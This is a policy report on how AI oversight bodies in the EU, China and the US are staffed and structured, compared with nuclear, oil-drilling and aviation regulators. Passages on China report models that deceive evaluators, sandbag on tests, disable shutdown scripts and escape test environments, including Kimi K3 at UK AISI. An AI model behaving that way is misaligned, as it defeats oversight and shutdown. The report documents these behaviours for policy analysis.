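| December 2024 | About 85 | |
| May 2025 | 100 | 140 by the end of 2025 |
| About September 2025 | More than 125 | Another 35 by the end of 2025 |
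| 2026, before August | More than 140 | |

Euronews (2024) reported that the first plan was for 80 recruits and 20 transfers from inside the Commission, with no extra money in the EU's long-term budget. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) gives the larger number, more than 140. The AI Office took about two years to reach a size that the Commission had announced for its opening. In August 2026 it advertised for 40 contract staff, according to the news site Forkast, which puts the new total at about 165. Forkast seems to have added the 40 to the 2025 figure of 125, but adding them to the more recent figure of at least 140 would give at least 180.

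Most of the AI Office's staff don't examine frontier models. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that over 40 people worked in the AI safety unit and that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That could mean as few as 21 technical staff in the unit. Other units also employ technical staff, and the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the AI Office in 2024. By comparison, UK AISI has more than a hundred technical staff.

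Outside estimates of the staff needed are much higher. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 30 people working on the AI Act and called for more than 200, in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Both estimates predate the Omnibus, which added more duties.

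The AI Office struggles to hire partly because of pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) found advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while packages at leading AI companies can reach seven figures. Unlike UK AISI, the Commission has pay scales that leave little room for exceptions. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two AI Office staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

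Nationality further limits whom the office can hire. Transformer describes EU citizenship as a requirement, and an informal wish to balance 27 nationalities slows hiring. But Euronews (2025) cites the Commission's position that its rules allow it to hire people from outside the EU under certain conditions. Such hires can also meet political opposition. When the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, for a senior economist's post that dealt with technology companies, French President Emmanuel Macron and others objected, and she withdrew.

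Slow hiring left the AI Office without a lead scientific adviser, whose job involves evaluating general-purpose models, when the duties on developers took effect. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty about nine months later. The Office has since filled it.

### Experts from outside

The Act gives the AI Office access to outside expertise that it can't hire. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for evaluating a model. The panel has 60 members with two-year terms that started in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*.

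The Commission can appoint panel members directly to test a model on its behalf. It can also choose other experts through an open call, keep a list of approved experts for later use, or hire evaluators through public procurement. A list could save weeks when a new model arrives, because the Commission would already have assessed the experts on it.

Evaluators must be independent of AI developers, but few people qualified to test a frontier model meet that requirement. Many have worked for the companies or tested models under contract. The July regulation requires the Commission to consider shared ownership, personnel and resources, and any contracts with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't require the Commission to reject everyone with such ties. Strict enforcement could leave hardly any experienced testers, while being lenient would mean that developers' contractors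 check the developers. The developer can also object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

Outside experts can increase the number of tests, but the AI Office's own staff still have to choose what to test, judge whether the tests were done well and defend the conclusions against the developer's lawyers. Outside evaluators can't easily do that after their contracts end.

### Promoting AI and policing it

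The decision that created the AI Office also tasked it with helping to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI and contributing to Europe's competitiveness and growth. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. Two of them, for AI safety and for regulation and compliance, handle most of the oversight. The other four work on robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for social benefit. The office also promotes the use of AI by European companies, especially small ones. *The European AI Office*, on the EU data portal data.europa.eu, describes the office's mission as supporting "those building Europe's AI future".

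This mission conflict differs from the one in the American Commerce Department because most leading developers are American. Wanting to help European industry gives the AI Office little reason to be lenient toward OpenAI. It could make officials lenient toward Mistral AI, the French developer, or make a justified penalty against an American company look like protectionism. Wanting to promote AI adoption gives the Office more reason to be lenient toward American developers, because European companies that build products on their models would suffer if the Commission withdrew one.

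The Omnibus is the clearest sign of the growth mission's influence. The Commission proposed the amendments that delayed the high-risk rules, and it presents them as a way to keep the law simple and friendly to innovation. However, the powers over frontier models remained intact and on schedule, so the case that the regulator has been captured is weaker than the Omnibus alone would suggest.

Trade pressure is probably the greater threat. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its law on digital markets. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaign groups then wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen, urging them to use the AI Act's powers with confidence. Writing to the politicians made sense because the Commission, not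 the AI Office, decides on fines, and it also negotiates trade with Washington.

Trump's threat didn't stop the AI Office from sending its requests for information to developers within the following month. But these requests place little burden on a company. A large fine or a recall would be a much better test of whether the Commission will accept a trade dispute to enforce the AI Act.

There is a good argument that the AI Office needs the Commission's backing. A small agency would struggle to threaten a company worth more than most European economies, while the Commission has spent decades fining large companies under competition law. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining those powers, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None led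 to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once the Commission was requesting documents and publishing preliminary findings. However, that enforcement team was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases. The AI Office can benefit from the Commission's reputation, but it will find it harder to get staff from the Commission who can test a frontier model.

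The Commission may also have less leverage when the American government controls access to a model. Lutnick's license rule for Fable and Mythos would have covered European testers. If the American government imposed such a rule again while the Commission was demanding access, the developer would have to risk either breaking American export law or paying a European fine. It could avoid the choice by keeping the model out of Europe. The AI Office would then have no test results, though criminals elsewhere might still use the model against European targets. Cooperation can sometimes avoid this problem. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos before the Commission had any power to demand it.

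### Proposals for an independent agency

In its June 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament called for the AI Office to be an independent EU body outside the Commission, with its own legal personality. It would mostly have coordinated national authorities and monitored the most capable models, with far weaker powers than the Commission later received. In the final negotiations, lawmakers made the Commission responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

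An independent agency would keep trade negotiators out of decisions about what to publish. It could also spend its whole budget on oversight, whereas the AI Office has to divide its staff between oversight and promotion.

EU law makes it difficult to give such an agency all of the AI Office's powers. In its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice limited how much discretion the institutions may delegate to separate bodies. The Court was more flexible in 2014, when it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to restrict short selling, but it relied on the precise conditions attached to that power. It would therefore be legally safer to let an AI agency test models and publish the results than to let it decide whether a model's risks justify a recall.

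Dividing the work this way would keep the Commission's authority behind the penalties and make it harder for the Commission to ignore or hide a bad result. It would help less with recruitment, since most EU agencies use the same staff rules and pay scales as the Commission.

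## China's pre-release reviews under its internet regulator

China, unlike the European Union, generally requires companies to complete a government review before they offer the public a chatbot or an image generator. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is responsible for online content and data security, conducts the review. The CAC is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission, and its notices carry both names. Its decisions therefore have the party's authority behind them, and companies can't treat them as technical advice.

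### How a content regulator came to review AI

The CAC was already regulating algorithms before chatbots became popular. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, took effect in March 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Separate rules cover "deep synthesis", meaning media that software has generated or altered, and require providers to verify their users' identities. Officials used to policing online content saw chatbots as another source of text for the public to read. China, like the United States with NIST, gave AI oversight to an organization that was already doing similar work.

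In July 2023 the CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which are still the legal basis for the reviews. The other six were the state economic planner, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security.

The CAC runs the reviews, but other ministries influence the rules. A research institute of the public security ministry, which oversees the police, helped draft the national test standard. In May 2026 the industry ministry and the economic planning agency joined the CAC in issuing a policy on AI agents. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, in which the industry ministry also appears to be involved. The science ministry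 signed the 2023 rules but has no visible stage of its own in the review process.

### From application to approval

The review applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. The requirement depends on the audience, so a company can use a model internally without a review, even if it is far more capable than a mediocre public chatbot that needs one. The voluntary American framework instead starts from a model's hacking ability. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, but it isn't clear that this counts as providing a service to the public, so the review may not cover it.

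The company first assesses its own service by testing the training data and the model's answers, and it submits a report when it applies. It follows *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. If the service runs on another company's model, that model must already have been through the process.

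The application goes to the CAC's local office, and a successful one ends with a "filing" at the national CAC. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a "registration" instead, which the local office handles alone. Generative services also need a second filing with the national CAC for their algorithms, according to lawyers at Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*). Once a service is running, it must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026).

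The table shows how many services had completed each process. The early figures come from a Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) report that Cui (2025) covered, and those for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The August figures come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), and the latest come from the CAC's November 20 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

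| Date | Filed nationally | Registered locally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| August 2024 | 188 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These are numbers of services, not of models or companies. Even so, the CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day including weekends and holidays. UK AISI has tested just over 30 models since 2023. Provincial offices share the work in China, and most of the services are probably unremarkable, but at that rate officials can hardly be examining each one the way UK AISI examines a frontier model.

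### The test questions and pass marks

The current test comes from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, means it is recommended rather than mandatory. But one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process, so applicants have good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

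The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight come under "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

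Three tests measure the model's answers.

| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

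The last test stops a developer from passing the others with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, along with subjects such as gender and health. A model that refused to discuss Chinese history would fail, so the developer has to train it to give acceptable answers.

The standard also covers training data. A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is "illegal and unhealthy" information. People then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. The developer must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

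These requirements are specific enough for an official to tell whether a company has met them, but less useful for predicting how the model will respond to questions nobody has tried. The standard suggests that developers keep a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is sensible engineering, but if the same questions appear in the assessment, a high score may show only that the model has learned them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker results on CAISI's unpublished questions illustrate this problem. The standard requires developers to update the question banks every month, which reduces the problem, but less so if the developer also writes the new questions.

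### What an internet regulator measures

The choice of questions reflects the regulator's job. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14:

17 × 50 = 850 and 14 × 20 = 280

Core values and discrimination therefore account for three-quarters of the 1,130 questions whose topics the standard specifies. The 31 risks do not explicitly include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A tester could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require one.

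Adding another category would not be enough, because the 90% pass mark is an average. Averaging makes some sense for content, where a regulator may tolerate a few objectionable answers in a thousand and catch them later with filters, but even one working recipe for a pathogen could cause serious harm. If the CAC added biological weapons as a 32nd risk with the usual minimum of 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, a model could answer all 20 dangerously and lose only one percentage point. A useful test for such weapons would need its own pass mark and specialists to judge whether the answers would work.

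The tests also measure a model's answers rather than its capabilities. A refusal gives some protection when the model is closed, but users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't repair the copies they have already downloaded. The standards committee, TC260, lists both weaknesses in its own *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

### Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control

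The committee's 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard that grew out of the document omits this warning. No test was removed, because the 2024 document's list of 31 risks didn't include these dangers either. The 2025 standard made the testing more detailed but didn't extend it to a broader range of risks.

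The committee instead covers the broader risks in separate frameworks, which it has published every year since 2024. It released the third at the opening of China's cybersecurity week on September 14, 2026. The CAC guided the work, and its data and technology center helped write the text, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The new framework raises several concerns that American or British safety researchers would recognize. It describes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities and reject instructions. It cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately did worse once they detected a test. It warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal could decide by itself to attack a computer system. It also raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop at a speed, or in a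 direction, that people can't control.

The framework is guidance, however, meant to build agreement on good practice. It also calls promoting innovation the first priority and lists foreign export controls among supply-chain risks. So the CAC has its own conflict between controlling AI and helping China compete in it, in addition to its interest in political content.

Other measures have more force. The May 2026 agent policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters the standard would be the first in the world (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). On September 1 a senior CAC official,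 Wang Lihong, warned of frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

The agent standard will matter more than the framework if it includes tests that a model can fail. Testers can't learn from written questions whether an agent will break out of a sealed environment. They have to give the agent tools, put it in one and watch what it does, which takes far more staff time than marking answers.

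### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China does have specialists whose work is closer to this, and several of their institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association started in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes.

The resemblance is limited. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the association mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models. The researchers find its leaders' claim of government support credible but couldn't establish the exact relationship. The association's telephone number and address are at Tsinghua University.

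The members of China's AI safety institute include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the automation institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two other members, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development, have ties to the industry ministry. The latter has little background in AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to advocate for development. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, founded only months earlier, is not listed as a member.

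A network lets the government avoid picking one institution over its rivals and gives foreign institutes a single counterpart. The prominent people involved include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They may have more influence on Chinese leaders than a new office of junior testers would.

Several members evaluate models themselves. They test for problems ranging from answers that harm China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals. But Singer and colleagues describe the quality of this work as "sometimes unclear", and they do not report that the association has any part in the CAC's reviews. An alarming result from a member laboratory could still reach the regulator through personal connections.

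### What outsiders can check

The Chinese system's greatest strength is that companies can't opt out. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the CAC doesn't have to negotiate for a review, and a developer that wants hundreds of millions of Chinese users has a strong reason to cooperate. Services must already be assessed, so officials could probably add cyber or biological tests by revising a standard, without a new law.

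Evidence that the reviews detect dangerous abilities is much harder to find. The November notice gives the number of approvals but not the number of rejections or any test results. A low rejection rate could mean that companies prepare well or that reviewers are lenient, but outsiders can't begin to tell without the figures. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts because companies in China compete fiercely and release new models rapidly. The standard asks companies to repeat their own assessment after an important update, which leaves much of the later checking to them.

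Foreign researchers can examine many Chinese models more easily than the Chinese reviews, because the models' weights are public. According to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), DeepSeek's service had completed its filing by the end of March 2025. However, the detailed public figures on a later DeepSeek model's hacking ability came from CAISI. In August 2026, researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got past the restrictions of a test environment at UK AISI. The CAC may have found the same behavior in its own review, or may never have looked for it.

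## Nuclear, offshore oil and aviation regulators that both promoted and policed

AI oversight bodies are too new to show how a mission conflict affects a regulator over decades. American regulators of nuclear power, offshore drilling and aircraft have much longer records, and each had a duty or a strong incentive to help the industry it policed. Investigators and historians have also examined these agencies' files, so the public knows far more about their internal disputes than about those at CAISI or the CAC.

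### Promotion and safety at the Atomic Energy Commission

After the Second World War, the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in controlling atomic energy. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb objected, and Congress chose civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the Army's plants and laboratories in January 1947.

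The AEC was a civilian agency, but its work was still mostly military. The 1946 law put secrecy and weapons production first and left no room for private nuclear power (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, mainly because it feared losing the lead in civilian reactors to other countries, above all the Soviet Union. The AEC now had to make weapons, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards.

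AEC officials took safety seriously, partly because they knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry. But they considered promotion more urgent because power companies hesitated to invest and Congress was threatening to make the AEC build reactors itself. Officials also found it easier to assume that someone would eventually answer safety questions than that someone would build reactors.

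A dispute in 1956 showed the effect. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design engineers understood much less well than ordinary reactors, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's own regulatory staff was more optimistic because the company had promised further tests. The commissioners approved a "conditional" construction permit, three to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily do this but said waiting might delay a very important program. The chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

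The AEC also tried to keep the experts' report private. It offered a copy to its oversight committee in Congress only on condition of confidentiality, and it refused to give one to the governor of Michigan.

Congressional staff then considered dividing the AEC but advised against it at the time, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, Senator Clinton Anderson proposed establishing the expert committee in law, publishing its reports on reactor applications, and holding a public hearing on each application. The AEC opposed all three, but Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which provided $500 million in government insurance for reactor accidents. Congress passed the package in 1957.

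This was much easier than creating a new agency, and it dealt with the actual fault in the Detroit case. The experts had identified the problem, but the commissioners could overrule them without the public finding out. After 1957 the commissioners could still overrule the experts, but they had to do it publicly.

The reforms didn't prevent a later loss of trust. In 1971, after small-scale tests of an emergency cooling system had failed, the AEC hurriedly issued interim rules, partly to avoid delays in licensing. The hearings on those rules took 135 days over a year and a half and revealed disagreements among the AEC's own experts. Also in 1971, a federal court ruled that the AEC had interpreted its environmental duties far too narrowly.

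James Schlesinger, President Nixon's new AEC chairman, accepted the ruling and told nuclear companies not to expect the agency to fight their battles. An agency's leader can therefore change its priorities without a reorganization. But Schlesinger won back only some of the critics, and nothing prevented a later chairman from returning to the old approach.

### What the split of 1974 changed

Nuclear power's opponents wanted to divide the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) because they thought it was too close to the industry. The industry had complaints too, and after the Arab oil embargo Nixon asked Congress for an agency that would concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. It moved regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and gave research and development to another new agency, which became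 part of the Energy Department in 1977. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the NRC later survived an attempt to dismantle it.

The split changed who made the final decisions. The AEC's regulatory staff had worked for commissioners who were also responsible for the growth of nuclear power. The NRC's commissioners were responsible only for safety, and Walker and Wellock conclude that developmental priorities were less likely to override their judgments. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) goes further, crediting the separation with ensuring credible oversight. The agency is praising its own origins, and Walker and Wellock were its staff historians, but the change in who decided is established in law.

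The NRC took over the AEC's licensing work and many of its assumptions about accidents. Both agencies thought a serious loss of cooling water would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe. But in March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a small valve that had stuck open. The operators, confused by their instruments, reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half of the reactor's core melted, although very little radiation escaped.

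Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the operators. The NRC had been free of the promotional mission for four years by then, so a mission conflict is at best a partial explanation. Afterwards, the NRC set up an office to analyze data from operating plants and stationed at least two inspectors at each site, steps the AEC could have taken without being split.

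Separation can also make a regulator too cautious. A regulator responsible only for safety gets blamed for an accident but gets no credit for the electricity a safe plant produces, so it has little reason to approve anything doubtful. In 2024, Congress responded to complaints of this kind with a law requiring the NRC to add to its mission statement that it should work efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. The law partly restored the concern for those benefits that Congress had removed when it separated the two roles fifty years earlier.

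### Oil revenue and drilling safety

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated drilling safety. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* says the interior secretary created it by order in 1982 after a commission found that the US Geological Survey could not manage royalty collection. Grossman (2011) instead writes that the secretary, James Watt, created it to promote offshore drilling. Watt may well have wanted both to fix royalty collection and to promote drilling.

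On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The presidential commission that investigated traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It also blamed the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," the commission wrote, in a passage quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. It said this incentive was in tension with the agency's safety duties.

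The commission also found that MMS lacked capacity. Its funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. Companies were drilling in deeper water with more complicated methods, but the agency's oversight didn't become more sophisticated to match. Reports written for MMS had warned about blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency.

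Some of the technical standards for drilling came from the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for the oil industry. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report* recounts that the commission considered the institute compromised by these two roles. A regulator with few experts tends to depend on such standards because industry employs the people who know how to write them. A shortage of expertise can weaken an agency's independence even if nobody tells its staff to be lenient.

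The Interior Department renamed MMS in June 2010 and by October 2011 had divided its work among a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau. The commission had asked for more, including an independent safety agency within the department and fees on oil leases to provide adequate and predictable funding. The department created the new bodies by secretarial order, as Watt had created MMS in 1982, so they had no firmer legal protection than the agency they replaced.

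### Boeing's employees as the FAA's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. Congress largely removed the agency's duty to promote aviation in 1996, so the FAA no longer had a formal conflict of missions like the AEC's when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

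The most detailed official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but it relies heavily on internal documents and on reviews by the Transportation Department's inspector general and a panel of aviation authorities.

The law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including employees of the company whose plane they are checking. The FAA has done this for more than fifty years because it has few specialists and the manufacturer's engineers know the plane best. Aviation regulators in other countries do the same. Company employees who do this work act for the FAA, but the company pays and promotes them.

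A reform that began in 2005 weakened the FAA's connection with these representatives. Before then, the FAA appointed them individually, and each had regular contact with an FAA official. Under the new program, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 representatives, and Boeing managers handled most of their communication with the FAA. The change was partly meant to spare the FAA's specialists from constant questions. It did, but the specialists also heard about fewer problems as a result.

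The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The delegated work included safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had at first planned to review itself.

The FAA had too few people to do more. About 45 employees oversaw Boeing's 1,500 representatives. Only 24 of them were engineers, about one for every 63 representatives, and only six of those engineers were senior. The inspector general had already found in 2015 that FAA oversight of such programs often turned up paperwork errors rather than serious dangers.

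The House investigators identified four cases in which Boeing's representatives knew something important about the plane and the FAA didn't hear it from them.

| Period | What Boeing's representatives knew | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Boeing feared more certification work and pilot training if it called MCAS a new function | A representative approved describing it to outsiders as an addition to an older system |
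| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had trouble with it | Boeing made minor changes and found no real violation of its requirements |
| 2015 to 2018 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with a result he judged catastrophic | Boeing kept its assumption that pilots would respond faster |
| 2017 | A warning about conflicting sensor readings did not work on most 737 MAX planes | Boeing went on delivering planes without telling customers |

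In the 2016 case, the representative raised the problem inside Boeing. The representatives often had no specific duty to tell the FAA about a danger if they thought the plane complied with the rules. They also had reasons to keep quiet. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

FAA staff faced pressure inside the agency too. Senior managers overruled their own specialists on the rudder cables of Boeing's 737 MAX and the lightning protection of its 787. In a later survey, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of the staff surveyed replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

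A larger staff would probably have helped with MCAS. The aviation authorities' panel thought that FAA specialists with full knowledge of the software would likely have noticed that it could overpower the plane's other controls. But a larger staff would not have stopped managers from rejecting their specialists' advice. The investigators' evidence supports both explanations, and the two problems reinforced each other, because an office that can't check a company's claims has trouble resisting its pressure.

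Delegation also has a better record than these crashes suggest. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while company employees were doing much of the certification work. Delegation seems to work reasonably well for familiar parts, because the regulator knows from decades of experience what to expect. MCAS was new, so the FAA had less experience to draw on and needed more information from Boeing.

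Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. An expert panel that reviewed the program found that Boeing's changes reduced opportunities to retaliate against its representatives but didn't eliminate them. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation later held a hearing on the review.

### Evidence from a larger group of agencies

These cases are well documented because they ended badly. Presidents don't appoint commissions to study agencies with conflicting missions when nothing has gone wrong, so the cases can show how a conflict causes harm, but not whether agencies with several missions fail more often than others.

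Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of regulation, tackles that question in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). He used ratings from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire that the White House budget office applied to about a thousand federal programs between 2002 and 2008. Each program got a score out of 100:

score = 0.2 × purpose and design + 0.1 × planning + 0.2 × management + 0.5 × results

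Results counted for half of a program's score. Carrigan found that regulators that also did other work, such as collecting revenue or providing services, scored lower on average than other agencies.

This supports the suspicion that combining missions is harmful, but the ratings are an imperfect measure. They came from a White House office with its own political interests, and they measured a program against its stated goals, not by the number of accidents it prevented. The questionnaire also rewarded clear goals, which are easier to write for an agency with one job. Regulators with several purposes may have started with harder problems, so some of the difference in scores could have remained even if Congress had split those agencies up.

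Carrigan doubts that separation is always the remedy, and MMS is his main example. Its revenue staff worked mostly in Colorado, under a different manager from the people who regulated drilling, so the two missions were already largely separate inside the agency. An earlier scandal over employees who accepted gifts from oil companies mostly involved the revenue staff. He thinks MMS favored production largely because presidents, Congress and the public wanted more domestic oil, and a separate safety agency would have faced the same demands.

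Carrigan's argument is stronger for revenue than for leasing. The same part of MMS handled leasing and safety, so a manager there could feel both pressures at once. But leasing and safety staff also had the greatest need to share information, since a site's geology affects both its value and its dangers. Carrigan sees a trade-off, because combining functions can confuse an agency's goals, while separating them can make related work harder to coordinate.

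Like Barkow, the law professor Eric Biber thinks agencies tend to neglect goals that are hard to measure, especially when those goals conflict with the main one (*Too Many Things to Do*, 2009). For example, a forestry agency's managers can point to the timber they sell, but the harm to wildlife is harder to count.

Splitting the agency gives the neglected goal an agency to defend it, but in Biber's account it doesn't remove the conflict. Somebody still has to choose between timber and wildlife, and if two agencies dispute the choice, the one with more political support may win. So he also considers giving an outside agency the right to comment on decisions or the power to block them. The AEC's expert committee had the right to comment after 1957. Commenting takes few resources and preserves coordination, but officials can ignore the comments. A power to block is harder to ignore, but it can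 cause delay, and the agency that holds it may neglect the benefits of what it blocks.

### What carries over to AI testing

Officials can privately disregard the advice of CAISI's testers, much as they could disregard the AEC's experts in the Detroit dispute. The 1957 remedy would work for AI with few changes. A law could require CAISI to give its assessment to Congress and publish at least the conclusions before the government restricts or approves a model, while keeping dangerous details secret. This would limit the effect of the Commerce Department's growth mission without moving CAISI, and the requirement would apply equally if CAISI moved to the White House.

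AI oversight is especially vulnerable to the neglect that Biber describes, because attacks that testers prevent by finding a weakness in time don't appear in any statistics.

AI oversight already depends heavily on company staff and contractors, for the same reason the FAA's does. Chinese developers assess their own services before they apply to the CAC, and the American companies that signed the White House accord are each to hire their own auditor. The Boeing case suggests that the government should approve the people who do the checks, who should be able to contact its specialists without going through the company and be required to report a danger even if no rule covers it. It also suggests that the government needs enough experts to examine anything new itself. This last condition is the hardest to meet for frontier models, because so much about each one is new.

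Older regulators could also see the hazard more easily. A reactor stays in one place, and the NRC's resident inspectors can observe it for years. A crashed airliner leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and millions of ordinary flights show what normal operation looks like. An AI agent can run as many copies at once on a developer's computers, and the developer's records are often the only evidence of what they did. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a valve. Governments could station officials at AI companies as the NRC does at power plants, but those officials would need access to the records and a way to search them.

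The older regulators had more time as well. The FAA approved the 737 MAX four years after it first delegated work on the plane. The AEC's hearings on emergency cooling took a year and a half, and an AI developer might now release several generations of models in that time. The voluntary American framework allows the government at most 30 days with a model. Regulators were also able to ground the 737 MAX worldwide after the second crash, but nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model.

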